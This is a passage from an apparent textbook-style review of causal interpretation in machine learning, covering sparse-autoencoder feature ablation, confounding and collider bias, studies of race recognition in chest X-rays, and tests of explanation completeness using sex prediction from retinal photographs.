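An average can hide large effects that differ from item to item. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated single features in Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. They used the SAE's reconstruction as the baseline instead of the original activation, so that reconstruction errors would not count as part of the feature's effect.

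They used three kinds of SAE to examine features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Among the features with enough data, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 changed the scores in one consistent direction. Consistent effects were also rare among features that were active whenever the model copied a word or applied a rule from the prompt. This makes sense, because copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise the scores of different words.

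Such features can still be important. Ablating nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. A feature whose effect over the whole vocabulary has an inconsistent direction can also have a consistent effect on one chosen output, such as the rate of misaligned answers. But because of the inconsistency, an effect measured in one group may not hold in the other. If a feature raises the output by 1 in group A and lowers it by 1 in group B, its average effect is zero, although it widens the gap between the groups by 2. A comparison of groups should therefore report the effect in each.

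### Several sufficient features

If either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Some networks also compensate when a component is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a component that normally adds 10 to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only 3.

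Steering can succeed with many features that the model did not use. Vetter and colleagues found 25 features that could cause misalignment in their four models, but this doesn't show how many of those features were responsible for the misalignment after fine-tuning.

Researchers usually address this by combining tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers the evidence strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it and the results hold on new examples. When features may be redundant, researchers should ablate them together as well as separately. Testing every combination takes three ablations for two features but 1,023 for ten, so researchers normally test the whole set and a few chosen subsets. If removing the whole set eliminates the behaviour but removing any single feature does not, the set is necessary in those contexts,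 and there may be no fact about which feature was the cause.

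## Confounding: whether a feature explains the difference in the world

Ablation and steering can show that a model's output depends on a feature, but not why the feature is more common in one group. In the first section's hypothetical hospital, the printed letter affects the model's score, but it appears mostly on sick patients' images because their ward had a different scanner. Whether a feature is a cause in the world depends on how people came to be in each group and how their data was collected.

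### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Suppose a network can tell smokers' chest X-rays from non-smokers', partly because smokers more often have a flattened diaphragm. A third variable can be involved in such a difference in several ways. In these diagrams, an arrow means "affects":

- A *confounder* affects both group membership and the feature: smoking ← age → flattened diaphragm.
- A *mediator* carries the effect of group membership to the feature: smoking → lung disease → flattened diaphragm.
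- A *collider* has both group membership and the feature among its causes: smoking → having an X-ray ← broken rib.

In the following hypothetical data, half of the older people and a tenth of the younger people have a flattened diaphragm, whether or not they smoke:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 400 of 800 | 200 of 400 |
| Younger | 20 of 200 | 60 of 600 |
| All | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

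The difference of 16 percentage points comes entirely from age, because the smokers in this sample are older. If the rows were instead labeled "with lung disease" and "without lung disease", and smoking caused the disease and the disease flattened the diaphragm, the same 16 points would be entirely an effect of smoking. We can't tell from the numbers which description is right. According to *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, causal inference is impossible without a causal diagram, and the same data give different results under different diagrams.

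Colliders usually enter through the way data are selected. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people smoke, and 10% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a broken rib. Everyone with a broken rib gets an X-ray, as do half of the other smokers, because they cough, and a tenth of the other non-smokers. The X-ray archive then contains 110 smokers, of whom 20 (18%) have a broken rib, and 152 non-smokers, of whom 80 (53%) do. A network trained on the archive to identify smokers would learn to treat a broken rib as evidence that someone doesn't smoke. Retouching the rib in an image would change the network's output, and the rule would also work on held-out images from the archive. But among all 1,000 people, smoking and broken ribs are unrelated.

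### Race in X-rays

How networks recognise race in medical images is still unclear after several years of research. Gichoya and colleagues used patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social, political and legal construct that people often wrongly equate with genetic ancestry. Their networks recognised it with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, including on datasets not used in training.

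The obvious explanation is that the groups differ in body build, age or disease, and that these differences are visible in the images. To test this, the researchers tried to predict race from such variables without the images:

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses, in two datasets | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

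A score that depended only on these variables could not rank patients better than the best classifier that uses them directly. Two more flexible methods did no better than the regression that gave the figure of 0.65, so the recorded variables can't account for the result on X-rays. But the variables are crude summaries. Body-mass index is a single number, for example, while an X-ray partly shows where a person's fat and muscle are, so the comparison rules out body-mass index as the explanation but not body build.

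Gichoya and colleagues also tested the networks within narrower groups of patients. The AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass indexes and 0.91 to 0.95 among those whose X-rays showed no disease. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also did well, so differences between hospitals or machines are not necessary for the result.

Next, the researchers altered the images to find out where the signal was. It was still detectable after filtering that left no anatomy a person could recognise. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted also lowered it, but never below 0.67. When they divided the image into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and the model usually performed almost as well on a single square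 as on the whole image.

These results rule out a mark in one place, like the printed letter. They also suggest that the signal is redundant, which makes it hard to trace by removing one feature at a time.

The paper's abstract concludes that the networks do not rely on proxies for race or on variables related to imaging. The discussion is more cautious and better supported. It says only that the researchers could not identify a specific feature that explained the performance, and that a combination of features might be partly responsible.

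### Changing the mix of patients

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) found a much weaker signal in ultrasound videos of the heart. A network trained on 99,909 videos from Stanford predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 but race with AUCs of only 0.71 to 0.74. The AUCs for race fell to between 0.63 and 0.71 on patients from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.

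The researchers then deliberately changed the mix of patients. For instance, they made 80% of the White patients men and 80% of the other patients women, while keeping the training set the same size. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the mix of ages or sexes. By contrast, changing the racial mix hardly affected the networks' ability to recognise age or sex.

We can calculate what to expect from a network that detects only sex. Let b be the share of White patients who are men and also the share of other patients who are women, and let A be the network's AUC for sex. If the test patients have the same mix,

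AUC for race = 0.5 + (2b − 1)(A − 0.5)

With A = 0.84, the AUC for race is 0.5 when b is 0.5, 0.70 when b is 0.8, and 0.84 when b is 1, where race and sex are aliased in the training data. Duffy and colleagues likewise found that the AUC for race approached the AUC for sex at the upper end.

But the formula also shows that the sex mix contributes little in ordinary data. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. A network that detected only sex, with an AUC of 0.84, would distinguish these two groups with an AUC of 0.515. Balancing the sexes lowered the actual AUC for recognising White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57. The experiment shows that a network can get its racial signal from sex, but it leaves most of this network's modest signal unexplained.

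Some of the rest may come from disease. Duffy and colleagues predicted race from the patients' other diagnoses with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the network trained at Cedars-Sinai did from the videos. This is consistent with the network detecting disease, although two predictors with similar AUCs may use different information.

The ultrasound and X-ray studies are compatible because they started with signals of very different strength. An AUC of 0.62 from diagnoses leaves little to explain in ultrasound but much in X-rays. Duffy and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other kinds of imaging.

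### Brightness and machine settings

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels in each chest X-ray had each shade of grey and discarded the pixels' positions. The images of Black patients had more pixels in a range of dark shades and fewer in a range of light ones. A neural network that received only these counts predicted self-reported race with an AUC of 0.69, and the best method based on decision trees reached 0.77.

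The AUC of 0.77 for the brightness counts may be a mistake. It comes with an accuracy of 68.5%, while the neural network has almost the reverse on the same task, an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.68. If somebody swapped the two numbers, the brightness counts give an AUC of about 0.7. In either case they contain a real signal, but far less than the whole image does.

Burns and colleagues also checked whether the signal came from the scanner or its settings. They restricted the data to one scanner model, then to a single voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Networks that saw the whole image had an AUC of 0.99 with or without these restrictions. The brightness counts also worked about as well among male inpatients aged 60 to 80 as among all patients. The signal therefore does not depend on differences in scanner, voltage, exposure, age or sex. Body build remains a possible source, as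 the researchers acknowledge, because it affects how many pixels are dark or light.

William Lotter reached a different conclusion in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Nature Communications, 2024). *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Lotter found that technical factors contribute a lot to a network's ability to recognise race. One such factor is the view position, which is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. Patients who can stand usually face away from the source. If a patient is too ill to stand, staff often use a portable machine and take the X-ray from the front.

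The view position can therefore carry information about how ill people are and where they receive care. Gichoya and colleagues assumed that two of their datasets were free of such differences because all the patients had gone through the same process. But *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60.5% of the frontal images in one of the two, MIMIC-CXR, came from portable machines, so the process was not the same for everyone.

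Lotter's conclusion is compatible with the AUC of 0.99 that Burns and colleagues found under fixed settings, because a network may use the settings when they vary and other cues when they don't. Burns and colleagues also don't list view position among the settings they fixed, although using one scanner model may have made it more uniform.

### Studies from 2026

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether removing the area around the lungs would weaken the signal for race. They trained networks to detect diseases, using only frontal images and one image per patient, and then trained a probe for race on each network. They evaluated the probes on images from the training hospital and from another hospital. On the other hospital's images, the AUC for race was 0.623 with ordinary images, 0.593 with images cropped to a box around the lungs and 0.566 with everything outside the lungs blacked out. Cropping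 hardly changed the AUC for detecting disease, while blacking out the area outside the lungs lowered it from 0.742 to 0.696.

On images from the training hospital, however, neither method changed the AUC for race much. So the area outside the lungs seems to contain cues that carry over between hospitals, but the network could find other cues inside the lungs in the data it was trained on. The low starting AUC of about 0.63 also shows that a network trained to find disease retains much less information about race than one trained to recognise race.

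In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to put the cues into words. Their system describes samples of X-rays from two groups, has a language model propose differences, and scores each proposal on all the images. On test pairs with a known difference, its first answer was right 47% of the time. The team applied it to images that a classifier confidently labelled White or Asian. The White group's images differed in the placement of tubes and catheters, among other things. For the Asian group, seven of the top ten descriptions emphasised normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

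The evidence from Shen and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that non-biological confounders largely drive the recognition of race. They compared the images without intervening on the classifier, so tubes in the images may differ between the groups without affecting its output. They also did not balance the patients for age or disease, and their system can propose only differences that a model can describe. If tubes and disease were the main cues, race should be much harder to recognize in patients without visible disease, but Gichoya and colleagues found AUCs above 0.9 in those patients.

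Kim and colleagues asked whether disease predictions depend on information about race. In six pretrained networks, probes told Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. The researchers subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from race, then trained new disease classifiers. The AUC for disease fell by an average of only 0.0015. Removing information about heart failure, which was harder to decode than race (AUC 0.774), lowered the disease AUC by 0.018.

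These reductions were larger for characteristics more strongly associated with the disease at that hospital. The strength of association, measured by the odds ratio, accounted for about half of the variation in the reductions. The hospital's patients therefore partly determine which characteristics a classifier depends on, and the list might differ at another hospital. Kim and colleagues call their measure associational because subtracting one characteristic also removes whatever correlates with it. The measure also covers only linear use of a characteristic, since a neural network could still predict race from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.91.

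### What remains unexplained

The X-ray studies show that body-mass index, recorded diagnoses, a local mark and the choice of scanner cannot individually account for an AUC above 0.95. Brightness and view position contribute, but nobody has shown that they account for most of that performance. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* describes the explanation as unknown and suggests that it may involve disease severity and general health in different groups.

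A decisive study would have to control for several candidate cues at once, because any one of them may be enough to separate the groups. For example, researchers could match patients on detailed measurements of body composition, view position and disease severity, then train a new network on the matched patients and measure how much of the signal remained. If the AUC fell to 0.6, the matched variables would account for most of the signal. If it stayed at 0.95, something else would explain it.

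### Matching, stratifying and adjusting

*Matching* selects members of the two groups who are alike on the suspected confounders. In the smoking example, we could keep 400 older and 200 younger people from each group. In each group, 220 of these 600 people have a flattened diaphragm, so the difference disappears. But this discards 400 people from each group, and the result may not apply to people like them.

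*Stratifying* compares the groups within each row of the table. The rows must be narrow enough that the confounder varies little within each one. If the older smokers were mostly in their eighties and the older non-smokers mostly in their sixties, age could still produce a difference between them.

Shen and colleagues used both methods to compare pneumonia patients who died with patients who survived. They grouped the patients by sex and ten age bands, then sampled equal numbers of deaths and survivors from each group. The patients who died in hospital had more tubes and catheters. Severe illness leads to both tubes and death, so this difference does not show that the tubes killed them. Matching removes confounding only from the variables used to match, and these did not include severity.

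One can also balance the test data without changing the model, as Glocker and colleagues did for networks that detect disease. In MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lungs appears in 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans, and the Black patients are younger on average. Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets, allowing repeats, in which race, age and disease were balanced. This reduced the differences between racial groups in true and false positive rates, so those differences came partly from the make-up of the original test set. The remaining differences could come from something the networks learned or from a variable that was not balanced.

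Deliberately varying the mix, as Duffy and colleagues did, is closer to an experiment. If the AUC for the group label rises and falls with the mix, the network can use the suspected confounder as a substitute. But each mix requires a new network, so the results describe what networks of this kind can learn rather than what the original network learned. The method also requires enough people in every combination of group and confounder.

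*Adjustment* keeps everyone in the sample and corrects for the imbalance by calculation. In the smoking example, we could weight each group so that older people make up 60% of it. The share with a flattened diaphragm is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% in both groups. A regression can make a similar correction for many variables at once, but its answer depends on having the right formula for how they affect the feature.

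All these methods require *overlap*, meaning that both groups must contain people of each type. If every smoker were old and every non-smoker young, no calculation could separate the effect of smoking from that of age. Overlap is harder to achieve with more variables, since 20 yes-or-no variables define more than a million types of people.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create an error. If we want to measure the whole effect of smoking, adjusting for the lung disease it causes will remove some of that effect. Adjusting for a collider can produce a difference where there was none, as happened in the X-ray archive because it included only people who had an X-ray.

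### Random assignment

If a researcher assigns people to two groups by coin toss, nothing about them can affect which group they join. Age, illness and every unmeasured variable then differ between the groups only by chance, so the researcher does not need to list the possible confounders. If the groups' embeddings later differ by more than chance would explain, and nobody has treated the two groups' data differently, the assignment caused the difference.

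However, random assignment protects only the comparison between the groups as they were assigned. A confounder or collider can still be introduced afterwards, for example if one group's photographs come from a better camera or if the sickest members of one group leave the trial. Random assignment also doesn't identify the mechanism. A drug might change a patient's X-ray by changing their weight, without affecting the lungs directly.

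Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning has a similar advantage, because the researcher decides which training to add. But when a study compares patients with and without a disease, or patients of different races, the groups existed before the study began, so every causal conclusion depends on assumptions about how else the groups differ.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

Nobody can assign race at random, and scholars have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to call it a cause. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued for the motto "no causation without manipulation". On this view, smoking can cause a difference between X-rays because we can imagine the same person not smoking. Race is more like an attribute than a treatment, because it isn't clear what it would mean for the same patient to have had a different race, or how much of that patient's life would have to change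 too.

Critics of this view reply that a cause need not be something people can alter. The moon causes the tides, although nobody can move it. On the manipulation account in the first section, C causes E if changing C would change E, whether or not the change is practical. But this reply still requires a definite idea of the change, which is difficult to give for race.

Another response is to study something narrower, such as the effect of *perceived* race, which researchers can test by sending employers identical job applications under different names. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) develop this idea in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, treating race as a collection of elements, some of which can change. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that features such as social roles may be part of what a category like sex consists of, rather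 than effects of it. If so, a diagram with an arrow from sex to each of these features would be wrong.

The dispute affects which variables to adjust for. In the Cedars-Sinai data, 71% of Black patients and 60% of White patients had high blood pressure, and 41% and 25%, respectively, had chronic kidney disease. Duffy and colleagues treat such diseases as confounders that a network can use as shortcuts. They also describe such systematic differences as a sign of structural racism. But if unequal conditions made more Black patients ill, and the illness changed their hearts, the illness is a mediator.

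Removing known diseases from the comparison can be legitimate when testing whether the images contain a racial signal apart from those diseases. But the diseases are part of why the two groups' images differ, so an explanation of that difference should include them. The same problem arises with sex, where matching men and women on height would remove a difference that sex helps to produce.

### Finding unknown effects in randomised trials

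Even in a randomised trial, researchers normally have to decide in advance which effects to measure. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) uses an SAE to look for effects nobody predicted. The method turns the trial's raw data into embeddings with a pretrained model, then into SAE features, and tests which features the treatment changed.

Testing thousands of features produces false alarms, as we saw in the section on SAEs. Another problem is that a feature may respond slightly to something other than its main concept. Suppose a fertiliser trial produces photographs of treated and untreated plots, and the fertiliser affects only the number of flowers. A "flower" feature's activation rises by 0.5 standard deviations. An "insect" feature also responds weakly to flowers, so its activation rises by 0.05. With 200 plots in each group, the standard error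 of each difference is 0.1, so only the flower feature stands out. With 20,000 plots in each group, the standard error is 0.01, and the insect feature's rise is five standard errors above zero. That would pass even a strict correction for multiple tests, and collecting more data would only strengthen the apparent evidence that the fertiliser affects insects.

Mencattini and colleagues address this with Neural Effect Search, a procedure that stratifies the data further in each round. In the example, once we have found the flower feature, we can compare treated and untreated plots with similar flower activations, and the difference in the insect feature should disappear.

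This kind of stratification can introduce a new bias because the treatment has already affected the flowers. Suppose rain increases both flowers and insects. Untreated plots with as many flowers as the treated ones will tend to be rainier, and so have more insects. The number of flowers is a collider, caused by both fertiliser and rain, and stratifying by it makes the fertiliser appear to reduce insects. This bias can arise even if the fertiliser was assigned at random, which would prevent confounding in the original comparison.

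Mencattini and colleagues tested the procedure on partly artificial data and then on a real ecological trial. They describe the trial result as the first successful unsupervised discovery of a causal effect in a real scientific trial. One trial can't show how often the procedure would miss an effect or report a false one.

### Adjusting for what a text contains

When groups already exist, the confounder may be a property of a text. Suppose we want to know whether reading on a phone makes people more likely to share news articles. An article's topic may influence both which device people read it on and whether they want to share it. Any adjustment must therefore account for the topic, which may not have been recorded.

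Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, try to do this with SAE features. A text representation must be rich enough to include the confounder, but matching on hundreds of numbers leaves almost no overlap. An SAE might satisfy both requirements, because it has many features but only a few are active in each text. The procedure is as follows:

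1. Train an SAE on the texts' embeddings. Most of the tests used 128 features, of which 32 were active in each text.
2. Select a small set of features that predict group membership.
3. Check on held-out texts whether the remaining features improve the prediction, and if so, select more.
4. Compare the outcomes of the two groups after adjusting for the selected features.

The researchers tested this on real texts with artificial groups and outcomes, so that they knew the true effect, which was always 2. Topics influenced both, but the methods saw only the texts. One method of adjustment was matching. The other was *double machine learning*, which predicts both group membership and the outcome from the text and then uses the parts it could not predict to estimate the effect. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect:

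| Method | One topic (religion) | Three categories of topic | Several topics per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.286 |
| Topic model, matching | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.034 |
| All SAE features, matching | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Selected SAE features, matching | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| All SAE features, double machine learning | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.132 |
| Full embeddings, double machine learning | 0.120 | 0.191 | 0.291 |

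Matching on SAE features worked well in the first two tests. In the third, which used European Union laws with several topics each, it did no better than the older topic model. Adjusting for the full embeddings was worse than not adjusting at all. Zhong and colleagues suspect that simple prediction models learn the topics less well from dense embeddings than from SAE features.

The good results required discarding much of the data. Matching on all SAE features kept at most 0.4% of the texts in the treated group. Matching on only the selected features kept 82% in the religion test but just 0.42% of the laws. Such small samples produce wide confidence intervals, which helps explain why the intervals from matching on all features contained the true effect in 92 to 95% of simulations. The intervals from double machine learning were narrow and never contained it.

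Discarding nearly all the texts did not harm the average estimate here because the simulated effect was the same for every text. In real data, the effect on the few matched texts might differ greatly from the effect on the rest. Zhong and colleagues assume that the effect is uniform, that the texts contain every confounder, that the two groups overlap, and that the texts existed before anyone joined a group.

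A researcher can partly check these assumptions by looking at the selected features. When religion was the confounder, one of the features the procedure selected most often was about references to scripture. If the selected features were unrelated to any plausible confounder, or an expected topic were missing, the researcher would have reason to distrust the result. But a sensible list doesn't prove that the adjustment is complete.

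### Changing a text to test its effect

One can study how a feature of a text affects its readers by editing texts to create the two groups. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* by steering a language model with an SAE feature. One application is finding out what makes a comment at a local council meeting seem civil. They look for features that distinguish civil from uncivil comments, have the model write versions with different amounts of a feature, and propose to assign these versions to readers at random.

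Random assignment makes the readers of the different versions comparable, but the texts may differ in more than the intended feature. Suppose steering makes a comment politer and also 20 words longer. If the added politeness raises readers' ratings by 2 points and each extra word raises them by 0.05, the ratings differ by 3 points. This is the correct effect of the whole edit, but it overstates the effect of politeness by 1 point.

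Controlling for the rest of the text is difficult because the text's embedding also contains the feature. In this study, embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether a text had a high or low amount of the feature. Texts with the same embedding then have no variation in politeness, which is another failure of overlap. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove whatever they can predict from the feature from each coordinate of the embedding, and control for what remains.

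They prove that the resulting error is at most 2Lδ. Here δ is the largest difference, other than in the feature itself, that remains between the high and low texts after the adjustment, and L is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of that difference. In the example without any adjustment, δ is 20 words and L is 0.05 points per word, so the error can't exceed 2 points, and it is actually 1. In practice, nobody knows δ or L, so the formula shows what good steering and good controls must achieve but can't be used to calculate a bound for a real study.

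The researchers generated 607,500 texts from council comments, political advertisements and Reddit posts. Adjusting for the altered embeddings gave much smaller errors than adjusting for the full ones. But no human readers took part. The researchers simulated the outcomes from the same altered embeddings that the method then controlled for. Any confounding information that the alteration had removed therefore could not affect these outcomes, although it might well affect real readers.

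## How much of the separation an explanation accounts for

An explanation can name features that differ between the groups and affect the model's output, yet leave out most of what separates the groups. In the studies of race in X-rays, for example, age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. The *completeness* of an explanation is the share of the separation that its named features account for.

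### Three tests of completeness

One test is to *rebuild* the separation. We measure the named features in every item, train a new classifier on those measurements alone, and compare its held-out AUC with the model's. The new classifier must be able to capture interactions between features, because a linear one would miss a difference like the matching coin tosses in the section on feature attribution.

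Another test is to match the groups on the named features, as one would on a confounder, and check how well the model still separates the members of each matched pair. If the explanation is complete, the AUC within these pairs falls to 0.5.

An explanation can pass both tests and still name the wrong feature if that feature always occurs together with the one the model uses. Suppose a model identifies smokers in photos by their yellow teeth, and the same people have yellow fingers. An explanation that names the fingers will pass both tests, and only an intervention, such as retouching the fingers, would show that the model does not use them.

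The last test is to repeat the rebuilding and matching on a new sample. Researchers usually name features because they differed in the data at hand, and features stand out partly by chance, so the difference tends to shrink in a new sample. This sample should preferably come from somewhere else, because two samples from the same hospital may share the same printed letter.

### Why AUC exaggerates completeness

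It is tempting to divide one AUC by the other, but AUCs do not add up. Suppose that each feature follows a normal distribution with the same variance in both groups, and that the features are independent within each group. If the averages of feature j are dj standard deviations apart, the best classifier separates the groups by a distance D, where

D² = d1² + d2² + … + dk²

AUC = Φ(D/√2)

The squared distances add up, so each feature has a definite share of D². Now suppose the model has an AUC of 0.955 and the named features alone reach 0.80. Working backwards from the formula gives:

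| Features used | AUC | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.955 | 2.40 | 5.75 |
| Named features only | 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| All the others | 0.93 | 2.08 | 4.33 |

The named features account for 1.42/5.75, or a quarter, of the squared separation. If we instead compared how far each AUC rises above 0.5, their share would be 0.30/0.455, or 66%, but the other features' share would be 94%, for a total of 160%. Matching the groups on the named features would lower the model's AUC only from 0.955 to 0.93. By the squared measure, the variables in the X-ray study account for about 5% of the separation by race.

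When features are correlated, there may be no single correct share of the separation to assign to each. Suppose two features each separate the groups by one standard deviation and have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. Together they give a D² of 1.33. Either one alone gives 1, which is 75% of the total, but adding it to the other contributes only the remaining 25%. Reporting both figures is best.

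### Equal AUCs, different features

The rebuilt classifier may have the same AUC as the model but use different features. For example, one classifier might identify sex from the angles of the retina's vessels and another from only the retina's colour. If both have an AUC of 0.80, each is right about 72% of the time with the best cut-off. If vessel angle and colour are also independent within each sex, the two classifiers give the same answer for 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%, of the photographs, whereas two classifiers that used the same feature in the same way would agree on all of them.

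We therefore need to compare the classifiers' answers item by item and check their rate of agreement against the 60% that accuracy alone would produce here. Combining the two scores also helps. The combination has an AUC of 0.88 if the classifiers use independent features, but stays at 0.80 if they use the same feature.

High agreement does not prove that two classifiers use the same information, since they may fail on the same blurred photographs for different reasons. Low agreement between accurate classifiers is more informative, because it means at least one uses information the other does not.

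### Sex in retinal photographs

The retina is a good place to apply these tests because networks can identify sex from it and ophthalmologists did not know how. Poplin and colleagues (2018) built the network with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) objected in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result and that Poplin's team had not shared the network. Ophthalmologists had proposed many explanations, including traces of mascara.

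Dieck and colleagues then trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs. It was 82.9% accurate, which they count as a successful reproduction. If the scores were normally distributed, that accuracy would correspond to an AUC of about 0.91, so the shortfall is smaller than it looks.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the amount of data. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, reached an AUC of 0.72 with about 2,500 photographs. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reached 0.93 with 173,819, and did so again when the researchers retrained it. Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 with 1.78 million. None of the later networks matched that AUC, but they leave no doubt that networks can identify sex.

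#### What the measured features achieve

The most thorough attempt to rebuild the separation uses the 42 measurements from the first section. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) describes them: four angles of the main arteries and veins, the position of the optic disc relative to the centre of vision, how oval the disc is, and 36 colour measurements taken at nine spots. A regression combines them into an index from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Its success rate was 63.2% for children of about eight, 77.9% for people in their twenties and 80.4% for people over 40.

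Yamashita and colleagues call these figures accuracies, as the first section did, but the 80.4% is almost certainly an AUC. They measured performance by AUC, according to their methods section. The index also averages 0.35 in men and 0.64 in women, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group. The averages are therefore 1.26 standard deviations apart, which implies an AUC of about 0.81 but an accuracy of only about 74%. So the gap between the measurements and the network is as wide as the difference between 0.80 and 0.97 suggests.

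On the squared measure, the 42 features account for about a fifth of the separation that the 0.97 network achieves and about a third of what the 0.93 network achieves. These shares are rough, because the measurements come from healthy eyes on a Japanese island and the networks' photographs come mostly from Britain and the United States. A proper comparison would apply both methods to the same photographs. The separation from the same measurements would be about twice that of a network with an AUC of 0.73, so how complete an explanation is depends on the model being explained.

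Other evidence suggests that the measurements miss something. Yamashita and colleagues excluded 555 of 2,208 normal eyes because they could not measure the features. But the network with an AUC of 0.93 was 77.0% accurate on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade.

Part of the missing signal may come from the fovea, the centre of vision, where the 42 measurements record only colour. That network's accuracy on the eye hospital's photographs fell to 69.4% when disease affected the fovea. This drop is only suggestive, because disease may also change other parts of the eye.

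#### What might lie behind the measured features

Men are taller than women and have longer eyes, so either difference might explain the index. If height explained it, taller women would have a more masculine index than shorter women. Yamashita and colleagues found a correlation of −0.40 between height and the index in the whole sample, but practically none within either sex (0.01 in men and −0.04 in women). Height therefore accounts for almost none of the difference in the index between men and women.

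Eye length accounts for slightly more of the separation. Within each sex, the index falls by about 0.03 for each extra millimetre. Men's eyes were 0.43 mm longer on average, which would lower their index by 0.015, or about 5% of the 0.29 gap between the sexes.

Smoking does not explain the difference either, although about 70% of the men smoked and only 15% of the women did. In their later study, Yamashita and colleagues found nearly the same index in smokers and non-smokers of the same sex.

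#### Testing one hypothesis at a time

Dieck and colleagues used their network to test specific explanations. In most women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might produce a patchwork in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so lack this patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have labelled them male, but it labelled 33 of 36 of their photographs as female.

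The researchers also covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the score in 80% of cases, and covering the area around the fovea, at the centre of the macula, did so in about 50%. They then marked the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of the marked areas barely distinguished the sexes. Looking through photographs that the network had classified confidently led them to the angles between vessels, one of the features that Yamashita's team had already identified.

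They found no difference in colour, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. Their predictions for raw and evened-out photographs overlapped little. This suggests that colour carries some of the signal in raw photographs and that a network can identify sex largely without colour.

Dieck and colleagues also taught the vessel angles to 210 people through an online quiz. After practising on 50 photographs, the participants classified 50 new ones with an average accuracy of 54%. The participants and the network classified different photographs confidently, so there is little sign that they used the same information.

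#### From saliency maps to fresh data

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, took the need for new samples more seriously. They treated pictures of what a network responds to as a source of ideas and tested the ideas on photographs that the network had never seen. The procedure had four stages:

1. Train a network on healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.73 on test photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on those from a public collection.
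2. Study saliency maps, along with photographs altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions had extra thick vessels and a sharper optic disc. This led to 14 hypotheses, each naming a measurement and a direction.
3. Test all 14 on 100 new photographs. The researchers took nine forward.
4. Test those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for multiple tests. Five passed.

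Men's vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length. They also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The differences were much smaller in the last stage, as these examples show:

| Measurement | Difference in 100 photographs (standard deviations) | Difference in 400 photographs (standard deviations) | Passed |
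|---|---|---|---|
| Branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Darkness around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage of the whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

A study that stopped after 100 photographs would have reported an impressive difference in vessel coverage that nearly disappeared in the larger sample. Even some of the five differences that held up are uncertain, because two passed narrowly, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048, and the 500 photographs came from only 367 patients, so they were not all independent.

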